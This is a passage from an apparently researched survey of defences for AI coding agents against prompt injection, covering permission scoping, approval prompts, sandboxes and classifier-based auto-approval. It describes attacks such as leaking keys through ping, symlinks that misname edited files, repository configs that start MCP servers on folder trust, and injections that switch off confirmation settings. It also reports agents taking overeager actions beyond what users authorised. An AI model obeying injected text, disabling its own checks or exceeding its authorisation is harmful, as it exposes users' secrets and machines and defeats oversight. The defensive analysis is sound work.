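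This separation seems to account for much of CapScope's low attack success rate. With no restrictions, 47 attacks succeeded. A fixed list of forbidden paths and commands only reduced that to 46, because the attacks consisted of ordinary project operations. Permissions tailored to the task but shared by all the subagents still let 33 attacks through, compared with 3 under CapScope. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so most of the protection came from the harness.

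All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the main agent normally reads while inspecting the project. An injection there can affect how the main agent describes a step and which permissions the subagent receives for that step. CapScope can't stop an attack that uses a permission it has granted.

CapScope completed only four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agent, a far smaller loss than FIDES had on office work. This is the best available evidence that a check outside the model need not severely reduce the number of tasks a coding agent completes. But the test used a single model, qwen3.5-flash, and five small Python projects with one bug each. In two of CapScope's seven failed runs, the initial prediction had left out permission to write the file that needed repair. Such omissions would be more likely in a large refactoring or a change of dependencies.

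The average run time also rose from 145 to 316 seconds, partly because the model kept retrying calls that the harness had refused. CapScope needs a sandbox as well, because the permitted test program runs the project's own code, which may be malicious, and permitted search commands can read files outside the folders the agent is supposed to see.

### Permitting a tool or a particular use of it

A permission can also be too broad to help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. It needed no approval to run ping, a command that checks whether another machine responds, with any address. The attack used an injected instruction to make Claude Code leak secret keys through the address that ping looked up.

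*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about arguments as well as tools. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice, whereas a filter that can only add or remove whole tools would have to let the agent message anyone or no one. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) the set that the proposed rules would allow. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two sets:

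```
A(P') ⊆ A(P)    Progent applies the change automatically
otherwise       the change needs approval
```

A Progent update that limits Slack messages to Alice would take effect at once, but one that adds an email tool would need approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result could cause an update to loosen Progent's rules. The solver detects this, but detection helps only if someone refuses the update.

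On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, the system approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The attack success rate was 2.5 percent when the first set of rules was frozen, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. So most of the protection came from rules written before the model had read anything untrusted, as in CapScope. Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions, but a coding agent that keeps finding new files and commands might need many more.

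Progent has no comparable result for coding. Shi and colleagues connected it to OpenHands, a coding agent, but gave the agent the same office tasks. Their integration also doesn't cover an agent's built-in tools, which in many coding agents include the shell.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun et al., 2026) applies permissions to skills. Each skill comes with a manifest, a list of the kinds of action it needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. In one example, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, and the step's script uploads the document to the attacker's server. The manifest doesn't include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script. A second model determines which permissions a shell command needs by inspecting the command and any scripts it refers to.

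The researchers tested SkillGuard with 50 skills on Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It reduced the attack success rate from 35.3 to 20.7 percent for injections that blended in with the skill, and from 36.7 to 18.0 percent for obvious ones. Codex completed fewer legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, 78.0 percent compared with 97.6 percent without it, while the other two agents completed as many as before.

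The test may have understated the defence, because it approved everything a manifest declared and a careful user might have refused some of it. But it also made the defence look stronger in one respect, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the clean versions of the skills. A malicious publisher could write a manifest declaring that the skill needs to post to the web. Pan and colleagues conclude from the failures that some high-risk permissions need lists of allowed targets. Without such a list, permission to post to the web covers the attacker's server as well as the service the skill legitimately uses.

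### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from 2025, sets a limit for a whole session and needs no labels on individual texts. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions.

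A coding agent on a developer's own machine usually has all three. A team can remove access to private data by running an agent that handles strangers' pull requests on a separate machine with no passwords or private code. It can remove exposure to untrusted content by letting an agent with access to secrets work only on code the team trusts, but nearly all projects have third-party dependencies.

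The rule is easy to apply and would have prevented the theft of the configuration file, since an agent on the separate machine would have no password to send. It protects much less against the fake signing key, because that attack needs only untrusted input and the ability to edit a source file, a combination the rule allows. The damage happens later, when someone merges the change and runs the code with real users' data. To prevent it, the software would have to keep the untrusted label on the edited file after the session ends, so that the reviewer knows a stranger's text may have shaped the change.

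## Asking the user to approve privileged actions

A coding agent on a developer's own machine usually has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so under that rule a person should supervise it, in practice mostly by answering approval prompts. This defence needs no labels or special training, and a careful user can refuse a harmful action however cleverly the attacker worded the injection. But it works only if the harness shows prompts at the right moments and describes the action accurately, and the user reads them.

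### How a harness decides when to ask

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that each tool in VS Code, the editor that hosts GitHub Copilot's agent mode, can include a step that displays a confirmation message before the tool runs. Installing an extension or running any tool from an MCP server always requires confirmation. Reading a file doesn't, because approving every read would be tedious.

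According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the session's permission mode before checking the user's allow rules. In accept-edits mode, it approves file operations. In bypass mode, it approves every call that reaches the mode check, except for a few actions that no mode approves automatically. In the default mode, the call goes on to the allow rules, which list tools and commands that the user has approved in advance. If no rule covers the call, Claude Code asks the user to approve it.

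A mistake in the logic that decides when to ask can remove the prompt. VS Code used to let the agent fetch pages from certain trusted sites without asking, but it compared web addresses so loosely that some outside addresses passed as trusted. In 2025, a security researcher at GitHub showed that an instruction in a bug report could exploit this to make the agent send the user's GitHub access token to a stranger. A second tool, meant for previewing local websites, opened outside addresses without asking. VS Code now asks before either tool opens a new address.

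### Four tiers and ten ordinary actions

Maloyan and Namiot propose four tiers of actions as a compromise between tiring the user with too many approval requests and letting attacks through with too few. The harness runs silent actions without telling the user, shows logged actions in an activity feed, asks the user before running confirmed actions, and refuses blocked ones. They define the tiers by category, and the table applies those categories to ten things a coding agent might do.

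| Action | Tier | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Open a source file in the project | Silent | Reading within the project |
| Search the project for a function's name | Silent | Reading within the project |
| Edit a source file | Logged | Writing to project files |
| Edit the agent's settings file in the project | Logged | Writing to project files |
| Run the test suite | Confirmed | Shell command |
| Install a package | Confirmed | Shell command and network request |
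| Open a library's documentation on the web | Confirmed | Network request |
| Read a file in another project | Confirmed | Access across projects |
| Read the project's file of database passwords | Blocked | Access to credentials |
| Edit the file that the shell runs at startup | Blocked | Changing the system |

The settings file counts as an ordinary project file, so the agent could change its own permissions and the user would see only a line in the activity feed. The password file is also inside the project, so one rule lets the agent read it without notifying the user, while another blocks the read. The harness therefore has to identify which files hold credentials and apply the stricter rule to them.

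The confirmed tier also includes all shell commands, the action a coding agent repeats most. In the running example, the agent runs the tests, opens the library's documentation, fixes the code and runs the tests again, which takes three prompts for a small fix. A longer task could easily require dozens. The user also gets the same kind of prompt for a command that lists changed files as for one that deletes them.

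### Current defaults

Vendors change their defaults often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would follow. According to its documentation, a terminal or VS Code session starts in manual mode if nothing else sets the mode.

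Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Codex asks the user to trust a project and then asks separately about the project's hooks. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session.

| Product | Runs without a prompt | Needs the user's decision | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions the classifier approves | Trusting the folder, and sometimes an action the classifier has blocked | August 2026 |
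| Claude Code, manual mode | Reading files | Trusting the folder, shell commands, edits | Undated guide |
| Codex | MCP servers defined by a trusted project | Trusting the folder, each of the project's command hooks | August 2026 |
| Copilot in VS Code | Reading files, edits within the project | Shell commands, MCP tools, new web addresses, installing extensions | 2025 |
| Cursor | MCP servers defined by a trusted project | Trusting the folder, edits | May to July 2026 |

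The row for manual mode relies on *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide from Claude Code Playbook. Claude Code has a bypass mode that approves everything automatically, and by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in it. The survey by Maloyan and Namiot rates Claude Code as low risk partly on the mistaken grounds that it has no such option.

### One-time, session and permanent approval

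A user can often approve more than a single call. A one-time approval covers only the current call, a session approval covers similar calls until the session ends, and a permanent approval is stored as a rule. According to the Playbook, a "don't ask again" approval in Claude Code lasts until the end of the session for edits but persists in the project's folder for shell commands.

Longer-lasting approvals reduce the number of prompts by covering calls that the user hasn't seen. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the example of a user who allows one legitimate change to the shell's startup file. If the harness stores that approval, an injection can later change the same file without prompting the user. NVIDIA's red team therefore recommends that a harness never store approval for an action that crosses the sandbox boundary.

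Most users have turned off some approval prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules that allowed any command starting with an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or contact a server. Sixty-two percent had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

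The prompt before a shell command therefore gave almost half of these users little protection, even before Anthropic changed the default. Some of the sessions in bypass mode may run in disposable containers, where skipping prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

### How often users catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's August article also reports an experiment on how well people review commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it was harmless.

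The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. According to the article, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
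| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, so they would have been a poor backup for it.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the usual explanation, approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. But people who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the fall could be because the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt were less careful from the start.

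Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers also approved 83 percent of the early commands. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may have correctly assumed that nothing in the test environment could do any damage.

That last possibility is the main weakness of the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, where their own code and passwords weren't at risk, and a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also sells the product that replaces the human reviewer, and its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four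 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

The article also reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, but this is weaker evidence, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some dialogs. But a plan also gives them much more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one because they prefer a different design.

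Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

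All these figures come from one vendor. NVIDIA's red team also warns that users habitually approve actions without reviewing them, but it offers no measurements. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's article in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it entirely believable that constant prompts lead to unsafe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands. An independent study of developers working on their own repositories would be much better evidence than either the 97 percent figure or the experiment.

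### Prompts that name the wrong file

The testers in Anthropic's experiment could at least see the dangerous commands. A user can't meaningfully consent to an action if the approval prompt misdescribes it.

*GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, is the clearest example. In early 2026, Wiz tested six coding assistants on a repository containing a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but points to another one. The link had the name of a project settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that controls who can log in to the machine. The README asked the agent to edit the settings file, and all six assistants could be led to change the sensitive file instead.

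| Assistant | What the user saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed in May |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Anthropic disputed the report, but current versions warn |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the edit | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
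| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the edit | No fix |
| Augment | No prompt | No fix |

In Claude Code, the link's real target appeared in the model's reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. As a simple fix, the harness can follow the link before it shows the prompt, display the file it leads to, and warn the user if that file is outside the project.

The Hacker News reports no sign that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack. It also reports that a second company, Adversa AI, had found the same weakness in May in six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. Adversa AI says the attack turns the user's approval into "theater".

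### Prompts that hide what a command will do

An approval prompt can show the exact command without making clear what running it will do. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's software stopped with an error message that recommended an ordinary setup command, and the agent ran the command to fix the error. The command started a script that fetched further instructions from outside and executed them, giving the attacker control of the machine with the developer's rights.

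The repository itself contained no malicious code for a reviewer or scanner to find. A user who saw the setup command in an approval prompt would have had no reason to refuse it, because real projects routinely use such commands.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will actually run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. This would help with short scripts, but an ordinary installation can run thousands of lines from many packages, and few users would read them. The harness also can't display a download before the script has fetched it, and the server may send something different the next time. For commands like these, limiting what the program can access protects users more dependably than describing the program to them.

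The trust dialog that appears when a developer opens a new folder has the same problem on a larger scale. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) examined this dialog in four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, a repository's own settings could define an MCP server, which can be any program, and approve it. The agent started that program as soon as the user trusted the folder, before the model had done anything. The program ran outside any sandbox, so it could read passwords and other projects on the machine.

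Only Gemini CLI listed the servers it was about to start. Cursor CLI gave a general warning about MCP, and the other two asked only whether the user trusted the folder. All four preselected the option to trust the folder, so the user could accept by pressing Enter. Older versions of Claude Code warned that the project's MCP configuration could run code and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. Version 2.1 replaced that dialog with a generic one.

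Adversa AI recommends that vendors add a separate dialog for MCP servers, with refusal as the default, and ignore any settings in project files that approve those servers. In the meantime, an organisation can set a central policy that no project can override. Adversa AI's technology chief told Help Net Security that he had rarely seen anyone use such a policy securely (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*).

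Separate prompts for each kind of file can't cover every way a project runs code. Codex's hook review covers each hook's exact definition, but not the scripts the hook refers to. Datadog Security Labs got around that review by putting a program in the project's MCP configuration. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change which program ran when the harness called Git at startup. Neither method needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without credentials.

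Attackers already use project files this way. The Hacker News describes a worm called Miasma that planted agent configuration files in a Microsoft Azure repository, so that its code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories.

### Prompts that arrive too late or not at all

Windsurf showed its accept and reject buttons only after the agent had saved the edit. In the GhostApproval test, rejecting the edit might have restored the file, but the attacker could already have used the edited version. Amazon Q Developer had the same flaw, and its undo button gave users even less reason to think they were authorising anything.

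Copilot in VS Code also saved edits before the user chose to keep or undo them, so that the agent could work through several files in steps. This is usually harmless because source code does nothing until someone runs it, but a configuration file can take effect immediately. In GitHub's test, the agent changed the settings for an MCP server, and VS Code reloaded them and started a different program before the researcher could respond. GitHub has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the project and developed a confirmation step for sensitive files inside it.

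An automated build server has no user present to approve privileged actions. Claude Code skips its trust dialog when it runs without a terminal, as it does in Anthropic's official tool for GitHub. In Adversa AI's test, a stranger's pull request could therefore start a program with access to the server's passwords and keys. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on code that someone has already reviewed, and on machines without production credentials.

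### Settings that turn off the prompts

Even an accurate approval prompt doesn't protect the user if an injected instruction can turn it off. Embrace The Red's security blog post *GitHub Copilot* explains how this happened in the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier (CVE-2025-53773). The agent could write to project files without approval, and one of those files contained the setting that disabled every confirmation. Once an injection got the agent to change that setting, the agent could run shell commands without asking.

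The blogger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and two other researchers found it independently. The public record from 12 August, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as affected. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Microsoft's fix requires the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly. The fix may have been incomplete. In a post reproduced by Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, a researcher claims that there is a way around it and says that Microsoft released a second fix by late November.

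Protecting one setting leaves others open. Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also write to files that define tasks and MCP servers. Developers often use several agents in one project, as Embrace The Red points out, so an agent that can't change its own settings might still change another agent's.

NVIDIA's red team recommends a stricter rule, under which the agent can never modify such files, even with the user's approval. A developer who wants to change a setting has to edit the file by hand. This adds little work, because developers rarely change these settings, and it prevents an attacker from getting the change approved by someone who clicks through every prompt. Rules files are a harder case because many developers like the agent to keep its own notes there, but NVIDIA includes them in the ban.

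### Whether trusting a folder settles the matter

Anthropic rejected both GhostApproval and TrustFall as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. It told Wiz that the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and then approved the edit. It told Adversa AI that trusting a folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers. Anthropic had fixed an earlier flaw that let a server start before the trust dialog appeared, because nobody had consented at that point.

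This position has some merit. A developer who runs a stranger's code without an agent takes much the same risk, and no harness can make a malicious project safe to trust. The agent also couldn't do its job if the project were never allowed to run its own tools.

It is more convincing for TrustFall than for GhostApproval. Trusting a project could reasonably include running its programs, but the dialog should say so. Claude Code's dialog mentioned executing files only "here", in the folder. Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line, only whether users know what they are accepting. But a prompt for an individual edit exists because trusting the folder did not approve that edit. If the prompt names the wrong file, the user has approved a different action from the one the harness carries out. The harness can easily look up the real file, while the user would have to inspect the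 repository by hand.

Anthropic's Claude Code now follows the safer design and warns users before writing through a link to a sensitive file. Wiz says that versions 2.1.173 and later give this warning. Anthropic says that it introduced the warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz sent its report. The two accounts don't fully agree, because Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The warning may not have appeared in every case at first.

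### Using a sandbox to ask less often

Many approval prompts exist because the harness can't predict what a shell command will do once it starts. According to NVIDIA's guidance, a harness can inspect a command before running it but loses control when that command starts another program. A sandbox enforced by the operating system covers every program that starts inside it. If none of these programs can write outside the project or contact an unapproved address, there is much less reason to require approval for each command.

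NVIDIA's scheme has four levels:

1. An organisation's list of forbidden files and actions, which no user can override by approving a prompt.
2. Free reading and writing within the project, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions that the work requires, such as reading one particular key.
4. A block on everything else, which the user can lift one case at a time.

Maloyan and Namiot's tiers require confirmation to run the test suite, while NVIDIA's scheme does not, because the tests run inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's scheme also needs no prompt for installing a package or opening documentation if the organisation has approved the site in advance. Suppose an agent runs the tests 30 times during a task, installs two packages and opens three web pages. The tiers would produce 35 prompts, while the sandbox would produce at most five, or none if the organisation has approved all the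 sites. Having fewer prompts also makes NVIDIA's advice against storing approvals more practical, since users would rarely have to repeat them.

These numbers are invented, and NVIDIA doesn't report how many prompts its scheme saves. Based roughly on Anthropic's experiment, the chance that a user refuses a dangerous command might rise from about 5 to 17 percent if the command appeared early in a short series of prompts instead of after 50 others. Users would still approve most dangerous commands, so the stronger argument for a sandbox is that it limits what a command can do after a careless approval. In the 0DIN test, for example, blocking unapproved connections could have stopped the attacker from taking control of the machine even though the setup command ran.

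How much a sandbox protects depends on what it covers. Many products sandbox only shell commands, while hooks, MCP servers and scripts in skills run outside it. TrustFall used this gap. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts, preferably on a virtual machine, because simpler sandboxes share the host's operating system kernel. VS Code can run Copilot's tools in a container or on a temporary cloud machine. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex blocked internet access by default in 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, though users could allow selected sites or the whole internet.

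Secrets inside the sandbox are still at risk if the agent can reach any outside service. NVIDIA suggests starting with no credentials and supplying only those the current task needs, ideally short-lived ones that the agent can't read directly. In the running example, the agent could then fix the failing test without access to the database password.

A sandbox doesn't check the content of the changes it permits. The fake notice about a signing key leads to an ordinary edit of a source file within the project, so under NVIDIA's scheme the agent could make that edit without asking for approval. The developer's best chance to catch it would be when reviewing the finished code.

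## Letting a classifier approve actions in the user's place

Even in a good sandbox, a coding agent sometimes needs to install a package from a new site, push its changes or use an outside service, and someone has to decide whether to allow it. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's auto-review for Codex now let a second language model make these decisions. This avoids the problem of a person getting tired of reading requests, but attackers can try to mislead the second model, just as they try to mislead the agent.

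Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### The checks in auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does.

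In the first layer, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results, including files, web pages and command output, before the model reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. The suspicious text stays in the context, so the model can still follow it.

The second layer decides which actions may run. Claude Code takes each proposed call through a fixed order:

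1. It applies the user's own rules, which can block a call, force a prompt or approve the call. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every command that starts with Python.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that such edits are routine and the developer can inspect them later through version control. Protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
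3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits outside the project.

The classifier applies rules written in ordinary language. At launch, it had more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code without good reason, and bypassing review. By default, it treats everything except the project folder and the repository's existing remotes (the servers that hold its shared copies) as external.

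The user can override only some of these rules. Anthropic's configuration guide says that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. No request can override the built-in rule against sending private data outside.

The classifier runs in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

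When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way forward without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent receives it as a user message. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and adds a warning to the report if something looks wrong. *When Context Gets Root* tested its delegation attacks on harnesses with no approval step, so the attacks' high success rates don't show how well this check works.

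### What the classifier doesn't see

In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't argue for an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removed tool results because they can contain injections. Text on a web page can still mislead the agent, but it doesn't reach the classifier directly.

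Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. It also can't inspect a script the agent has downloaded, or use a command's output to confirm that a repository is public.

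Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having software collect the facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs a status check itself and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether a push is going to a public or private repository. Because these facts don't pass through the agent, an injection has much less chance to distort them.

A later change seems riskier because it has the classifier also read CLAUDE.md, the project's rules file, which any contributor can edit. The change is meant to let an instruction such as "never force push" guide both the agent and the classifier. But Anthropic ignores classifier settings stored in the project because a repository could otherwise supply its own permissions, and it is hard to see why prose in CLAUDE.md would be safer.

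User messages carry the most authority. *Ajar* (2026), a study comparing several defences for agents, had Claude Code propose a series of calls in auto mode. When the instruction to make a call was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is mostly the right behaviour, because users may ask for what they like, but it makes the labelling mistakes described earlier more dangerous.

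### The failing test under auto mode

In the running example, the agent first runs the test suite. A narrow allow rule may approve the command. If none does, the classifier compares the command with the developer's request and should approve it. The agent then opens the library's documentation, which auto mode also allows by default.

The probe scans the page before the model reads it. If the probe detects the passage about the configuration file, it adds its warning, and the model will probably ignore the passage. If the probe misses the passage, or the model follows it despite the warning, the agent first reads the configuration file, a step that needs no review. The agent then tries to send the file to an outside address, and that call goes to the classifier.

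The classifier isn't given the documentation page, but it can judge the call without it, because the developer asked for a test to be fixed and the call would send a password to an unknown server. Anthropic uses almost the same example to explain the design.

The fake notice about a signing key is much harder to catch. The probe may flag the notice, but the harmful step is an edit to an ordinary project source file, which the classifier doesn't review. The classifier does review a later push, and it sees the earlier edit then. To reject the push, it would have to recognize that the new key isn't the developer's, and the only evidence is in test output that it can't read.

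### Codex's auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to cross the boundary, for example to use the network or write to another folder. In auto-review mode, a separate reviewing agent answers these requests, but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some tool calls |
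| Agent's messages | Hidden | Shown, except private reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden | Relevant ones shown |
| Reading more files | No | Yes, when it needs context |
| After repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

*When Context Gets Root* describes Codex's reviewer opening test scripts to see what a command would run. This gives it an advantage over a classifier that sees only the command, but injected text can reach the reviewer through tool results and files. In the running example, the reviewer could trace the request to send the configuration file back to the documentation page, but the page could also contain text meant to persuade the reviewer.

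Neither design checks the edit to the signing key, because that edit stays inside the sandbox. Codex also uses a tool's annotations, which the server's author writes, to decide whether some MCP calls need approval. A false annotation could therefore keep a call from reaching the reviewer.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how a classifier can reduce interruptions, using 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The classifier reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

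### Error rates from the two vendors

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, using three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, to measure false positives; 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| Stage | False positives, real calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, data theft |
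|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000. It also causes most of the misses, because the first stage let through 18 of the 1,000 thefts and the second released another 39 that the first had flagged. A team with valuable secrets might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage alone, at least for calls that send data out.

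The 17 percent figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", doesn't measure prompt injection, because nobody was attacking the agent in those 52 cases. Employees had refused the actions, or someone had flagged them afterwards, and they were hard to judge because they were close to what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push.

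An injected action can be easier to judge than this if it has nothing to do with the request, or harder if the attacker has disguised it as part of the task. The sample is also small, so nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 9 and 30 percent.

The data-theft figure is closer to prompt injection, but it covers only the classifier, and an injection has to get past the agent first. With probes, Opus 5 obeyed 0.18 percent of the injections in Anthropic's coding test. If the classifier then missed 5.7 percent of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 10,000 would succeed (0.0018 × 0.057 ≈ 0.0001). This assumes the two layers fail independently, which is doubtful because an injection that looks like a normal part of the work is more likely to get past both.

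OpenAI's results from April look somewhat better. Auto-review wrongly blocked about 0.9 percent of boundary requests that users had approved themselves. It missed 9.7 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7 percent of synthetic injections meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and tampering with data, the miss rate for injections rose to 9.8 percent, though they thought many of those cases weren't serious enough to block.

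These rates can't be used to rank the two products, because each company built its own tests and OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic. OpenAI's red team also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

### Anthropic's evidence from August

In an experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands they were shown. By August, Anthropic also had results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company it had hired to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

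The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. The overall gain is a good sign that Anthropic didn't simply fit the classifier to the examples it was given.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It found that serious unrequested harm was less than half as common under auto mode as under manual approval. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every other cutoff Anthropic tried.

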